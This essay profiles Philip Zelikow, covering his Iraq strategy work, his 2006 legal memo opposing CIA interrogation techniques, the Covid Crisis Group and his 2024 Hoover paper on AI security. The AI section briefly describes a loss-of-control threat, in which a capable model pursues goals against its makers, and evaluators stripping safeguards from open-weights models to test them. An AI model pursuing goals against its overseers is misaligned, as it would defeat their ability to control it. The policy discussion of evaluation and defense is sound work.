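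George Casey, the American commander in Iraq, learned of the phrase from Rice's testimony and asked, "What the hell is that?", according to a passage from Bob Woodward's *The War Within* in The New Republic's *Speed Reading 'the War Within'*. Rice told him it was his strategy. Casey later told Zelikow that he agreed with the ideas but thought the State Department should have consulted him.

Zelikow's larger complaint was that the commanders had never written a real strategy, meaning a document that ranked their objectives, explained how to reach them and gave the number of troops required. Officials in Washington had not insisted on one. In meeting after meeting, he said, "Baghdad briefs; Washington listens." He acknowledged that Rice's phrase was not such a strategy either. A battalion commander who has cleared a town still needs to know how many soldiers will stay there, and for how long.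 In spring 2006 Zelikow and another State Department official, James Jeffrey, wrote a set of proposals that Zelikow thinks partly foreshadowed the troop increase of 2007. He was also Rice's deputy in the strategy review at the end of 2006, just before he left the government.

### The 2006 memorandum

Zelikow estimated that detainee issues took up no more than a tenth of his time at State, but they became the best-known part of his work there. After September 2001 the CIA had held al Qaeda prisoners in secret prisons abroad and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. Zelikow (2009), in *Statement of Philip Zelikow*, told a Senate subcommittee that his concern began when the CIA refused to let the 9/11 Commission question these prisoners. He wrote the commission's recommendation that the United States and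 its allies adopt the minimum standard of humane treatment in Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions. The Bush administration did not accept it.

In June 2005 Zelikow and Gordon England, the acting deputy secretary of defense, wrote a paper proposing that the president announce new rules for detainees all at once. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, disowned the paper and took England off the issue. Zelikow and John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, then argued for months that every agency should accept the ban on "cruel, inhuman, or degrading" treatment. They succeeded in December, when Rice announced the ban as policy and Bush signed the McCain Amendment, which made it law for American officials anywhere in the world.

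By then the Justice Department had prepared a fallback argument. Steven Bradbury, who ran its Office of Legal Counsel, set it out for the CIA in *Application of United States Obligations Under Article 16* (2005), an opinion that was authoritative for the whole executive branch. Article 16 of the United Nations Convention Against Torture prohibits cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture. Bradbury concluded that it did not cover CIA prisons abroad, then considered what would follow if it did. The Senate had accepted the article only so far as it matched the Fifth, Eighth and Fourteenth Amendments to the Constitution. Bradbury set aside the Fourteenth because it binds the states, and the Eighth, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, because it protects only people convicted of crimes.

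That left the Fifth Amendment, under which judges ask whether official conduct "shocks the conscience." Bradbury thought the answer depended largely on whether the government had a reasonable justification, and he considered preventing another attack a very strong one. He added that the CIA had used the techniques on 28 of 94 detainees and the waterboard on only three, that medical staff monitored the sessions, and that American troops underwent similar treatment in training. He admitted he could not confidently predict whether a court would agree, but thought one was unlikely to consider the question.

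Zelikow answered him in *The McCain Amendment and U.S. Obligations under Article 16*, a six-page State Department draft dated February 15, 2006. He first established that the ban now applied to CIA interrogations in foreign countries. The State Department had agreed in 2005 that Article 16 did not cover them, but the McCain Amendment had removed that limit. Because the dispute now concerned the meaning of a treaty as well as the Constitution, the State Department shared responsibility for advising on it.

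He then argued that the Eighth Amendment also applied, because the Senate had borrowed the phrase "cruel and unusual" to describe forbidden conduct and had not restricted the treaty's protection to convicts. None of these constitutional rights applied directly to foreign prisoners abroad. The treaty incorporated all of them, so in his view Justice had no good reason to apply the Fifth Amendment and leave out the Eighth. The Eighth sets the lowest standard in American law, since it governs the treatment of criminals whom the state may execute. If Justice rejected the Eighth because no court had convicted these prisoners, it would have to apply the stricter rules that protect people awaiting trial.

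Zelikow accepted for the sake of argument that the CIA needed the information to protect the country, but he found no American precedent for excusing treatment that was cruel in itself, however pressing the need. Bradbury had agreed that some conduct was always off limits, and had tested for it by asking whether the techniques caused severe pain or lasting harm. Zelikow pointed out that this was roughly the test for torture. Article 16 expressly covers acts that "do not amount to torture," so a technique could pass Bradbury's test and still violate the article.

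To decide what was cruel, Zelikow used the objective evidence by which courts judge "evolving standards of decency." He knew of no authorized, systematic American program like this one in the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam or any later conflict. Cases on police and prisons suggested that some of the techniques would be lawful and several almost certainly would not. Other advanced governments facing terrorism had abandoned several of the techniques. He concluded that courts were least likely to uphold waterboarding, slamming prisoners into a wall, dousing them with water, stress positions and cramped confinement, especially in combination. Courts would probably uphold slaps, and might uphold nudity, sleep deprivation and a liquid diet, depending on how interrogators used them.

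The point about torture is the most damaging to Bradbury's argument, because his approach left Article 16 with very little to prohibit. Bradbury had also found no tradition of either condemning or condoning a program so carefully limited, and he treated this as neutral, while Zelikow counted the lack of precedent against the program. Zelikow's argument is stronger here, since Bradbury had described the program so narrowly that hardly any precedent could have matched it. Zelikow is less convincing on individual techniques. He acknowledged that he had not reviewed what American police and prisons did, so his ranking of the techniques is partly guesswork.

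The memo was a cautious legal brief, though some readers had expected moral outrage. The National Security Archive's *Approving Torture and Destroying Documents* (2012) highlighted Zelikow's remark that it was "fortunate" the Senate had avoided the vaguer and possibly stricter word "degrading." It also recorded his explanation that he had addressed only the law, not whether the program was wise or moral. The released text contains no warning about war crimes, although some later accounts say the memo gave one. Zelikow says he gave Rice that warning in June 2006, after the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions protected these prisoners. Violating Article 3 was then a federal felony, and he told her that many officials, possibly including her, might face prosecution.

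### What happened to the copies

Zelikow handed out the memo at a meeting of deputies from several agencies in February 2006, then left for the Middle East. When he returned, he heard that his colleagues would not discuss it and that someone wanted to collect and destroy the copies. He received the request informally and ignored it. In April 2009, after the Obama administration released the Justice Department's opinions, he disclosed the memo's existence in an article on *Foreign Policy*'s website and blamed the White House for the attempt to destroy the copies. He has not named the official who gave the order.

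State Department staff found a copy of the memo in their files. The National Security Archive (2012), a private research group in Washington, received it on April 3, 2012 through a Freedom of Information Act request. Spencer Ackerman, a reporter at *Wired*, also obtained a copy, according to Talking Points Memo's *The Other Torture Memo*. Both had requested it three years earlier. The only substantial deletion is in the passage on other governments. It is unsettled whether the attempt to destroy the copies broke the law. The Archive suggested in its commentary that the attempt might have violated federal records rules, while Zelikow said it was not obstruction of justice.

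The memo had no clear effect on policy. The old program had largely stopped by early 2006, and a Supreme Court ruling superseded the argument four months after Zelikow wrote the memo. In September Bush announced that he was moving the CIA's prisoners to Guantanamo and asking Congress for new legislation. Zelikow thinks he and his allies would have lost without Congress and the Court, but that it helped to have given the president detailed alternatives.

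### The 2009 testimony

At the Senate hearing in May 2009, Zelikow called the CIA's interrogation program "a mistake, perhaps a disastrous one," and a collective failure by officials and members of Congress from both parties. He wanted a public inquiry and took no position on prosecutions. He wrote that "of course" the program had produced useful intelligence, because the CIA had sole custody of some of the most important al Qaeda prisoners for years, and any good interrogators would have learned a great deal from them. He wanted to know what coercion had added and what harm it had done. It kept law enforcement and military experts off the interrogation teams, made allies reluctant to share intelligence, and complicated any future trial.

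His best evidence came from Iraq, where military, CIA and FBI interrogators were questioning al Qaeda members under basic international standards and their officers considered the results good. Zelikow later called this a natural "double-blind experiment," which overstates it, because everyone knew which rules applied and the two programs held different prisoners. But the CIA had claimed that coercion was uniquely necessary, and a successful program without it seriously weakens that claim.

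Zelikow also warned that if the techniques satisfied the Constitution, the government could in principle use them inside the United States on American citizens. Bradbury had tried to prevent this by arguing that ordinary criminal investigations involve different government interests. That distinction would protect a burglary suspect but give less protection to a citizen accused of planning a terrorist attack.

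In *What Went Wrong* (2010), the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of the hearing, Jeffrey Addicott, a law professor and former Army lawyer, argued that the techniques were not torture. He relied on a European Court of Human Rights ruling that British interrogation methods in Northern Ireland, including hooding, sleep deprivation and hours of standing against a wall, were inhuman and degrading but not torture. The ruling does not answer Zelikow, whose memo concerned treatment short of torture. If anything it supports him, since the judges condemned the British methods in nearly the words of Article 16.

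### Intelligence boards and consulting

Zelikow has also advised presidents as an outsider, and very little of that work is public. From 2001 to 2003 he served on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the president on how well American intelligence works. In 2011 Barack Obama appointed him to the same board, by then renamed the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. According to the Hoover Institution, few Americans have served on it for presidents of both parties.

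An undated biography on the website of the debate series Open to Debate lists Zelikow as a consultant to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and Hoover's announcement of his appointment in October 2023 calls him a strategic consultant to the Biden administration. Neither describes his assignments. He told the Senate in 2009 that while on Bush's board he had read many of the threat reports that followed the September 2001 attacks. He called some of them "apocalyptic" and said that some of the scares had never become public. These posts gave him unusual access to secret information, but outsiders cannot judge the advice he gave.

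### The Covid Crisis Group

In 2021 Zelikow began preparing for a national commission on the Covid-19 pandemic, modeled on the 9/11 Commission. Four philanthropies paid for the planning: the Rockefeller Foundation, the Skoll Foundation, Stand Together and Schmidt Futures, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. The planners expected Congress or the president to create the commission and take over their research. Senators from both parties supported the idea, but Congress left it out of the large spending law of December 2022, and President Biden did not appoint a commission. Zelikow and his colleagues decided to publish what they had learned as the Covid Crisis Group.

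The group's 34 members included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch; John Barry, a historian of the 1918 influenza; and Margaret Hamburg and Mark McClellan, who had run the Food and Drug Administration under a Democratic and a Republican president respectively. They spoke with nearly 300 people. Unlike the 9/11 Commission, the group was private and could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. Some members, such as Rajeev Venkayya and Carter Mecher, had worked on pandemic planning in George W. Bush's White House, so they knew the system well but were partly judging arrangements they had helped to make.

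In *Lessons from the Covid War* (April 2023), the Covid Crisis Group concluded that Americans' scientific knowledge far exceeded their organized ability to use it. It found that many people had improvised with skill and dedication in systems that made success difficult. The group criticized President Trump's leadership but said that many of the weaknesses long predated his presidency.

Obama's National Security Council staff wrote a pandemic "playbook" in 2016. Its 69 pages list questions for officials to ask as an outbreak grows, decisions for them to consider and the agencies that should be involved. When it became public in March 2020, Trump's critics presented it as a ready-made plan that he had ignored. Zelikow objected that it "did not actually diagram any plays."

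Having enough tests for the country, for example, is a goal. To turn it into a play, someone has to settle who designs the test, which companies will manufacture it, who pays them before anyone knows the demand, and what laboratories will use if the first version fails. In February 2020, many of the first test kits that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent to state laboratories gave unreliable results, and federal rules kept many hospital and university laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. Officials knew they needed tests but had no second source ready.

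The vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed, went much better, largely because its managers had worked out the details. They supported several vaccines at once, so that a failure in one laboratory would not stop the effort, and paid for doses before the trials had finished.

This does not quite excuse the people who set the playbook aside. A list of good questions is useful in January, while there is still time to find out that nobody can answer them. A more detailed plan might also have been written for the wrong disease, since much of the earlier preparation had assumed influenza. Better operations could not have settled every dispute, because parents and officials who disagreed about closing schools often weighed children's learning and the risk of infection differently.

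Zelikow extended the argument to foreign policy in "The Atrophy of American Statecraft," an essay in the January/February 2024 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Saying what to do is easy, he wrote, and "designing how to do it is the hard part." He argued that most of the federal government hands out money or sets rules, and that few parts of it can run an operation involving several agencies and often several countries. He again cited the pandemic, which by his count killed more than 20 million people worldwide, yet governments never formed a global alliance to fight it.

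The argument also applies to his own experience in Iraq, because "clear, hold and build" was a goal without an operational plan behind it. But the essay's idea is hard to test as an explanation of past failures. A critic can find an unplanned step after almost any failure, and some well-planned policies fail because the opponent is strong or the public will not support them. The idea is more useful before a decision, when officials can still ask who will carry out each step and with what money.

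## The Hoover Institution and the turn to AI security

Zelikow became a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution on October 16, 2023, after twenty-five years at the University of Virginia. He had been a visiting fellow at Hoover since 2019, according to his curriculum vitae (University of Virginia, 2024), or since 2020, according to Hoover's announcement. Condoleezza Rice was the institution's director by then. Zelikow said the move would give him the flexibility, colleagues and resources to write history while staying involved in public issues, but he did not mention AI.

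### Steps toward the subject

Zelikow does not seem to have explained how he came to AI, and few of the steps are documented. In 2014–15, on leave from Virginia, he returned to the Markle Foundation as a visiting managing director and helped lead "Rework America," an initiative on the country's economic future. He drafted the group's book, *America's Moment* (2015), about creating opportunity in a "connected age." This work shows an interest in how technology affects an economy, but his list of publications, which runs to about 2021, includes nothing on AI.

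Zelikow's turn to AI is easier to trace from November 2023, when Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He and his three coauthors on a later AI paper wrote that they had benefited from attending the summit, but didn't say which of them went. In July 2024 the Aspen Strategy Group, whose members are former officials and other policy experts, including Zelikow, spent four days on AI and national security. Graham Allison, his coauthor on *Essence of Decision*, recalled in *The National Insecurity of AI* that he left with fifty pages of notes. Some of the AI paper's ideas came up at that meeting. The group's 2024 essay collection, *Intelligent Defense*, includes nothing by Zelikow, but that August he made a video for Hoover on AI's promise and dangers.

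He also started a program at Hoover that year, the Workshops on Urgent Security Choices. John Bew, who had advised four British prime ministers, and Alexander Bick, a former planner on the National Security Council staff, joined him. The workshops deal with decisions that governments may face within one or two years and how to carry them out. When Hoover announced the program, it listed "a security agenda on AI" among these decisions, alongside energy, the world economy and allied defense. The AI paper came out of the workshops.

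### "Confronting Another Axis?"

The announcement also drew on *Confronting Another Axis?*, a May 2024 essay in which Zelikow (2024) put the risk of worldwide war at 20 to 30 percent and thought the danger might peak within one to three years. He compared the partnership of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea with the Axis powers before 1941 and with the Soviet-Chinese alliance of the early Cold War. In both earlier cases, enemy leaders changed course quickly for reasons that outsiders did not understand.

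One of his examples is a March 1951 estimate in which CIA analysts called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. Paul Nitze, the State Department's planning director, had assumed they were much lower. When Kent asked his own colleagues, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. None of them knew that Stalin had told his allies in January to prepare urgently for an invasion. The invasion never came, and historians still don't know why.

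Giving a number avoids Kent's problem, but the forecast is still hard to check, because the absence of a world war wouldn't show whether a 25 percent estimate of the risk was right. The essay is more useful on Taiwan. Zelikow thought China was more likely to take control of the island's air and sea borders than to invade. It would run customs and immigration while Taiwan went on governing itself, and the United States would have to choose whether to use force first. China could also steer exports from Taiwan's chip factories without touching the factories. He wanted Washington to prepare for the economic side of such a crisis, since even a limited war could lead to trillions of dollars in assets being frozen or seized almost overnight.

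Those factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Zelikow did not discuss AI in the essay. He referred only to the "great technological revolutions of this age."

### The 2024 proposal

By the end of the year he was writing about AI directly. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, published on December 4, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) proposed that the United States and its allies jointly study the worst uses of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and prepare defenses against them. Zelikow's coauthors were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the US government; and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, whose philanthropy had helped pay for the Covid planning. The paper does not indicate who contributed which idea.

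The authors start from two threats. One is hostile use of the best available models by "the worst people in the world", for instance in biology or in attacks on computer networks. The other is loss of control over a highly capable model whose goals conflict with those of its makers. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that reach or exceed the upper limits of human ability in most or all kinds of thinking, and they take no position on when it will arrive. They also allow that a dangerous breakthrough could come from a narrow, specialized system.

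The AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023 had already tested models from three leading companies before release. In these product tests, evaluators start with a company's model and look for ways it could do harm. Zelikow and his coauthors wanted the institutes to expand this work and to judge the quality of the companies' own tests instead of repeating all of them. They thought the findings could have force even without new regulation. Courts often rely on expert standards in liability cases, so an official finding that a product's catastrophic risks far outweighed its uses could expose its maker to ruinous claims.

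A hostile government could design its own model instead of starting with a company's product, and train it on military records or sensor data for a purpose no company would consider. To learn what such a model could do, evaluators would probably have to build something like it, using intelligence that companies don't have. They could then develop countermeasures, and they would also learn what signs of such a project intelligence agencies could look for. The 9/11 Commission had recommended a similar approach to surprise attacks.

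The authors called the capacity to do all this a "base camp," with AGI as the summit. They wanted "massive action" to build that capacity in 2025 and left open whether governments should pursue AGI themselves or follow companies to it. This is politically sensible because people who disagree about AGI can support the same first step. But it also postpones a hard question. Evaluators need models near the frontier, so they have to keep up with whoever is pursuing AGI.

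#### Three circles

International cooperation would have three circles. The smallest would do the secret defensive work. It would grow out of the existing agreement between the British and American institutes. The authors did not want it to expand automatically to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. China would have no part in it.

A larger circle would bring together the countries that supply the hardware and services for advanced AI. In one version, which the authors thought worth considering but did not endorse, leading countries would share the benefits of safe AI with others that agreed to regulate it at home. China could join if it created a safety institute. The widest circle would share scientific knowledge. China already took part in the international scientific report on AI safety chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua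 Bengio, who also read several drafts of the paper.

The suppliers' circle is the least convincing. According to the authors, the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the hardware supply chains outside China, and Washington was already using export controls to hold back rival AI programs. The authors mention such controls as one way to enforce the group's rules. It is hard to see why Beijing would join a group that might enforce its rules with the controls Washington was using against China.

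#### Companies and open models

Private companies would do most of the technical work, because the authors see no prospect of governments matching the companies' money and staff. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, allows the president to compel firms to participate and to claim chips or electricity for defense. The authors describe these powers but advise against relying on coercion or nationalization. They would rather the government offer companies long-term contracts, faster building permits and help guarding data centers. In return, companies would not be allowed to use this support to gain an unfair advantage over competitors.

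This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because a government that depends on a few firms needs them to stay profitable, as the authors acknowledge, but also has to judge whether their products are safe. They propose keeping the evaluating body separate from the regulators, which protects the companies' secrets but still leaves the government with a stake in the result. Cuéllar, one of the authors, had his own tie to the industry as a board member of an AI company.

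Zelikow and his colleagues make their firmest recommendation about open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. They say there should be a presumption against releasing a frontier model's weights until an independent evaluator has tested it. A company cannot recall the weights after releasing them, and it has no good way to see what users do with them. Users can remove the safeguards or retrain the model on virology papers, and later techniques may make the model more capable than it was when tested. Zelikow and his colleagues therefore want testers to remove the safeguards themselves and retrain the model on the kind of data an enemy might use.

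### What Zelikow said himself

In an early 2025 interview with the Hoover Institution, Zelikow said that he and his coauthors wrote the paper because the US government had no program for studying what adversaries could do with AI, and they thought it needed one immediately. This does not explain how he himself came to work on the subject.

He noted that well-informed people disagree about the danger of AI systems going rogue and said of his group, "we don't know who's right." He concluded that governments should study the threat so that they can prepare if it proves serious. The interviewer mentioned the investor Marc Andreessen and the Hoover economist John Cochrane, who opposed regulating AI preemptively. Zelikow answered that the paper did not call for research bans, which "would probably be futile." He argued that a government that isn't going to ban the research should be able to evaluate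 the risks and develop countermeasures.

He also said the approach did not rely on "preventive mandates." That description fits the paper's treatment of research better than its treatment of open models, because a presumption against release has little effect unless it is enforced. The authors suggest that liability for dangerous products could provide some of that enforcement and concede that new legislation may be necessary.

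Zelikow used nuclear fission as a partial precedent for AI. Governments did not try to ban work on fission, and the American government accepted a duty to stay at the frontier of the research. But governments did the main nuclear work themselves, whereas private companies have built the most advanced AI. He thought the history of oil and gas, telecommunications and aerospace was a better guide to working with those companies. He was willing to talk with China about general AI safety and a suppliers' group, but not to admit it to the inner group. He also urged the new Trump administration not to discard the government's testing skills as it sought to cut regulation.

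This seems to be his last long public statement on AI. The American Academy in Berlin, where he was a distinguished visitor in fall 2025, did not mention AI in its biography of him. In February 2026 he discussed American grand strategy with Robert Blackwill, who had first hired him at the White House, in the Hoover Institution webinar *Alternative U.S. Grand Strategies*.

### Objections

Most published arguments that bear on the proposal were written about something else. Zelikow and his co-authors themselves raise the most obvious worry, that building dangerous models to study them creates the danger. They call the work a "fraught, humbling, and morally challenging necessity" and compare it to vaccine research, in which scientists handle deadly pathogens in secure laboratories. They want governments to regulate the evaluators as strictly as work on the most extreme biological hazards. They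 also cite RAND researchers who doubt that companies can reach the highest level of security without government help.

The comparison with biology is less reassuring than they intend. Elsewhere they call attempts to improve oversight of highly risky research disappointing, "even in the United States." A model is also easier to steal than a virus, since a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Still, a government that refuses to do this work may not learn what an enemy's model can do until the enemy uses it. A reasonable compromise would be to build only what a specific threat requires, but they give no rule for deciding what a threat requires.

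Safety standards could also suffer if governments treat AI mainly as a security problem. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes this case in general terms, not as a review of the Hoover paper. Cold War risk analysis produced accepted limits on the danger from nuclear systems, and those limits still shape how engineers judge safety-critical and defense systems. Governments have not agreed on similar limits for AI, which leaves its developers free to promote weaker ones. Zelikow and his coauthors set military uses of AI aside, but they are open to this criticism too. They want evaluators to report the risks and elected governments to weigh them against the benefits, but they don't suggest how much risk would be too much. The limits they describe from the 2024 Seoul summit were ones sixteen companies had agreed to set for themselves.

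Leicht raises a related fear about power in *Locked Down*. Writing about the general trend, he expects governments to bring frontier AI under national security control in any case, and warns that this could leave it with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees." The Hoover authors preferred civilian institutes, which would help, but they expected security pressures to strain that arrangement.

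Nuclear comparisons have drawn objections as well. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, call a crash program like the one that built the atomic bomb a strategic mistake and prefer the Apollo space program as a model. They were responding to a congressional commission that recommended such a program in November 2024. Schmidt himself opposed the idea three months after the Hoover paper, warning with two coauthors that it could backfire, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*.

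This objection mostly does not apply to the Hoover paper, which does not call for a race to AGI and has a section on why nuclear arms control is a poor template. The paper notes that companies control the technology and that Washington and Moscow needed eighteen years to reach even a first nuclear agreement. But it also tells the democracies to "secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Chinese officials might have trouble distinguishing a secret allied program that builds dangerous models for defense from the kind of race Schmidt warned about.

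The last objection is that limits on open weights are too burdensome. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, weighed the benefits and risks of open models and advised the government not to favor openness or restriction yet. Zelikow and his coauthors respond directly to that report in the later Hoover paper. They accept that the future is uncertain but want testing to come first, because nobody can undo a release. That seems right for frontier models, and a test would burden researchers and small firms far less than a ban.

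The harder problem is foreign competition. The paper opens with a Chinese model from Tencent that outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 on a broad range of benchmarks. By late 2026 the best open-weights models were Chinese, and an American presumption against release does not affect those models. The authors admit that restrictions can reduce the spread of dangerous abilities but not prevent it, and argue that governments would then need threat assessment even more. That is a good argument for the base camp but a weak one for the presumption.

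### The proposals in late 2026

Some of the paper's recommendations have since moved forward, but there is no good evidence that the paper caused this. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 had already made the American institute a hub for classified testing, and the authors were building on it. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

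Congress has yet to settle whether the government should review AI models before release. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) described three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's proposal would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None had become law as of December 4, 2026.

Talks with China have gone further than many people expected. In June 2026 Zelikow's Hoover colleague Niall Ferguson wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that he saw little sign of an arms control agreement. A month later Dodge and Hochberg argued against seeking one at all in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, "U.S. and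 China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions," September 2026). Zelikow had thought talks of this general kind were possible. The talks do not cover the secret work of his inner circle, and outsiders would have difficulty finding out how far that work has gone.
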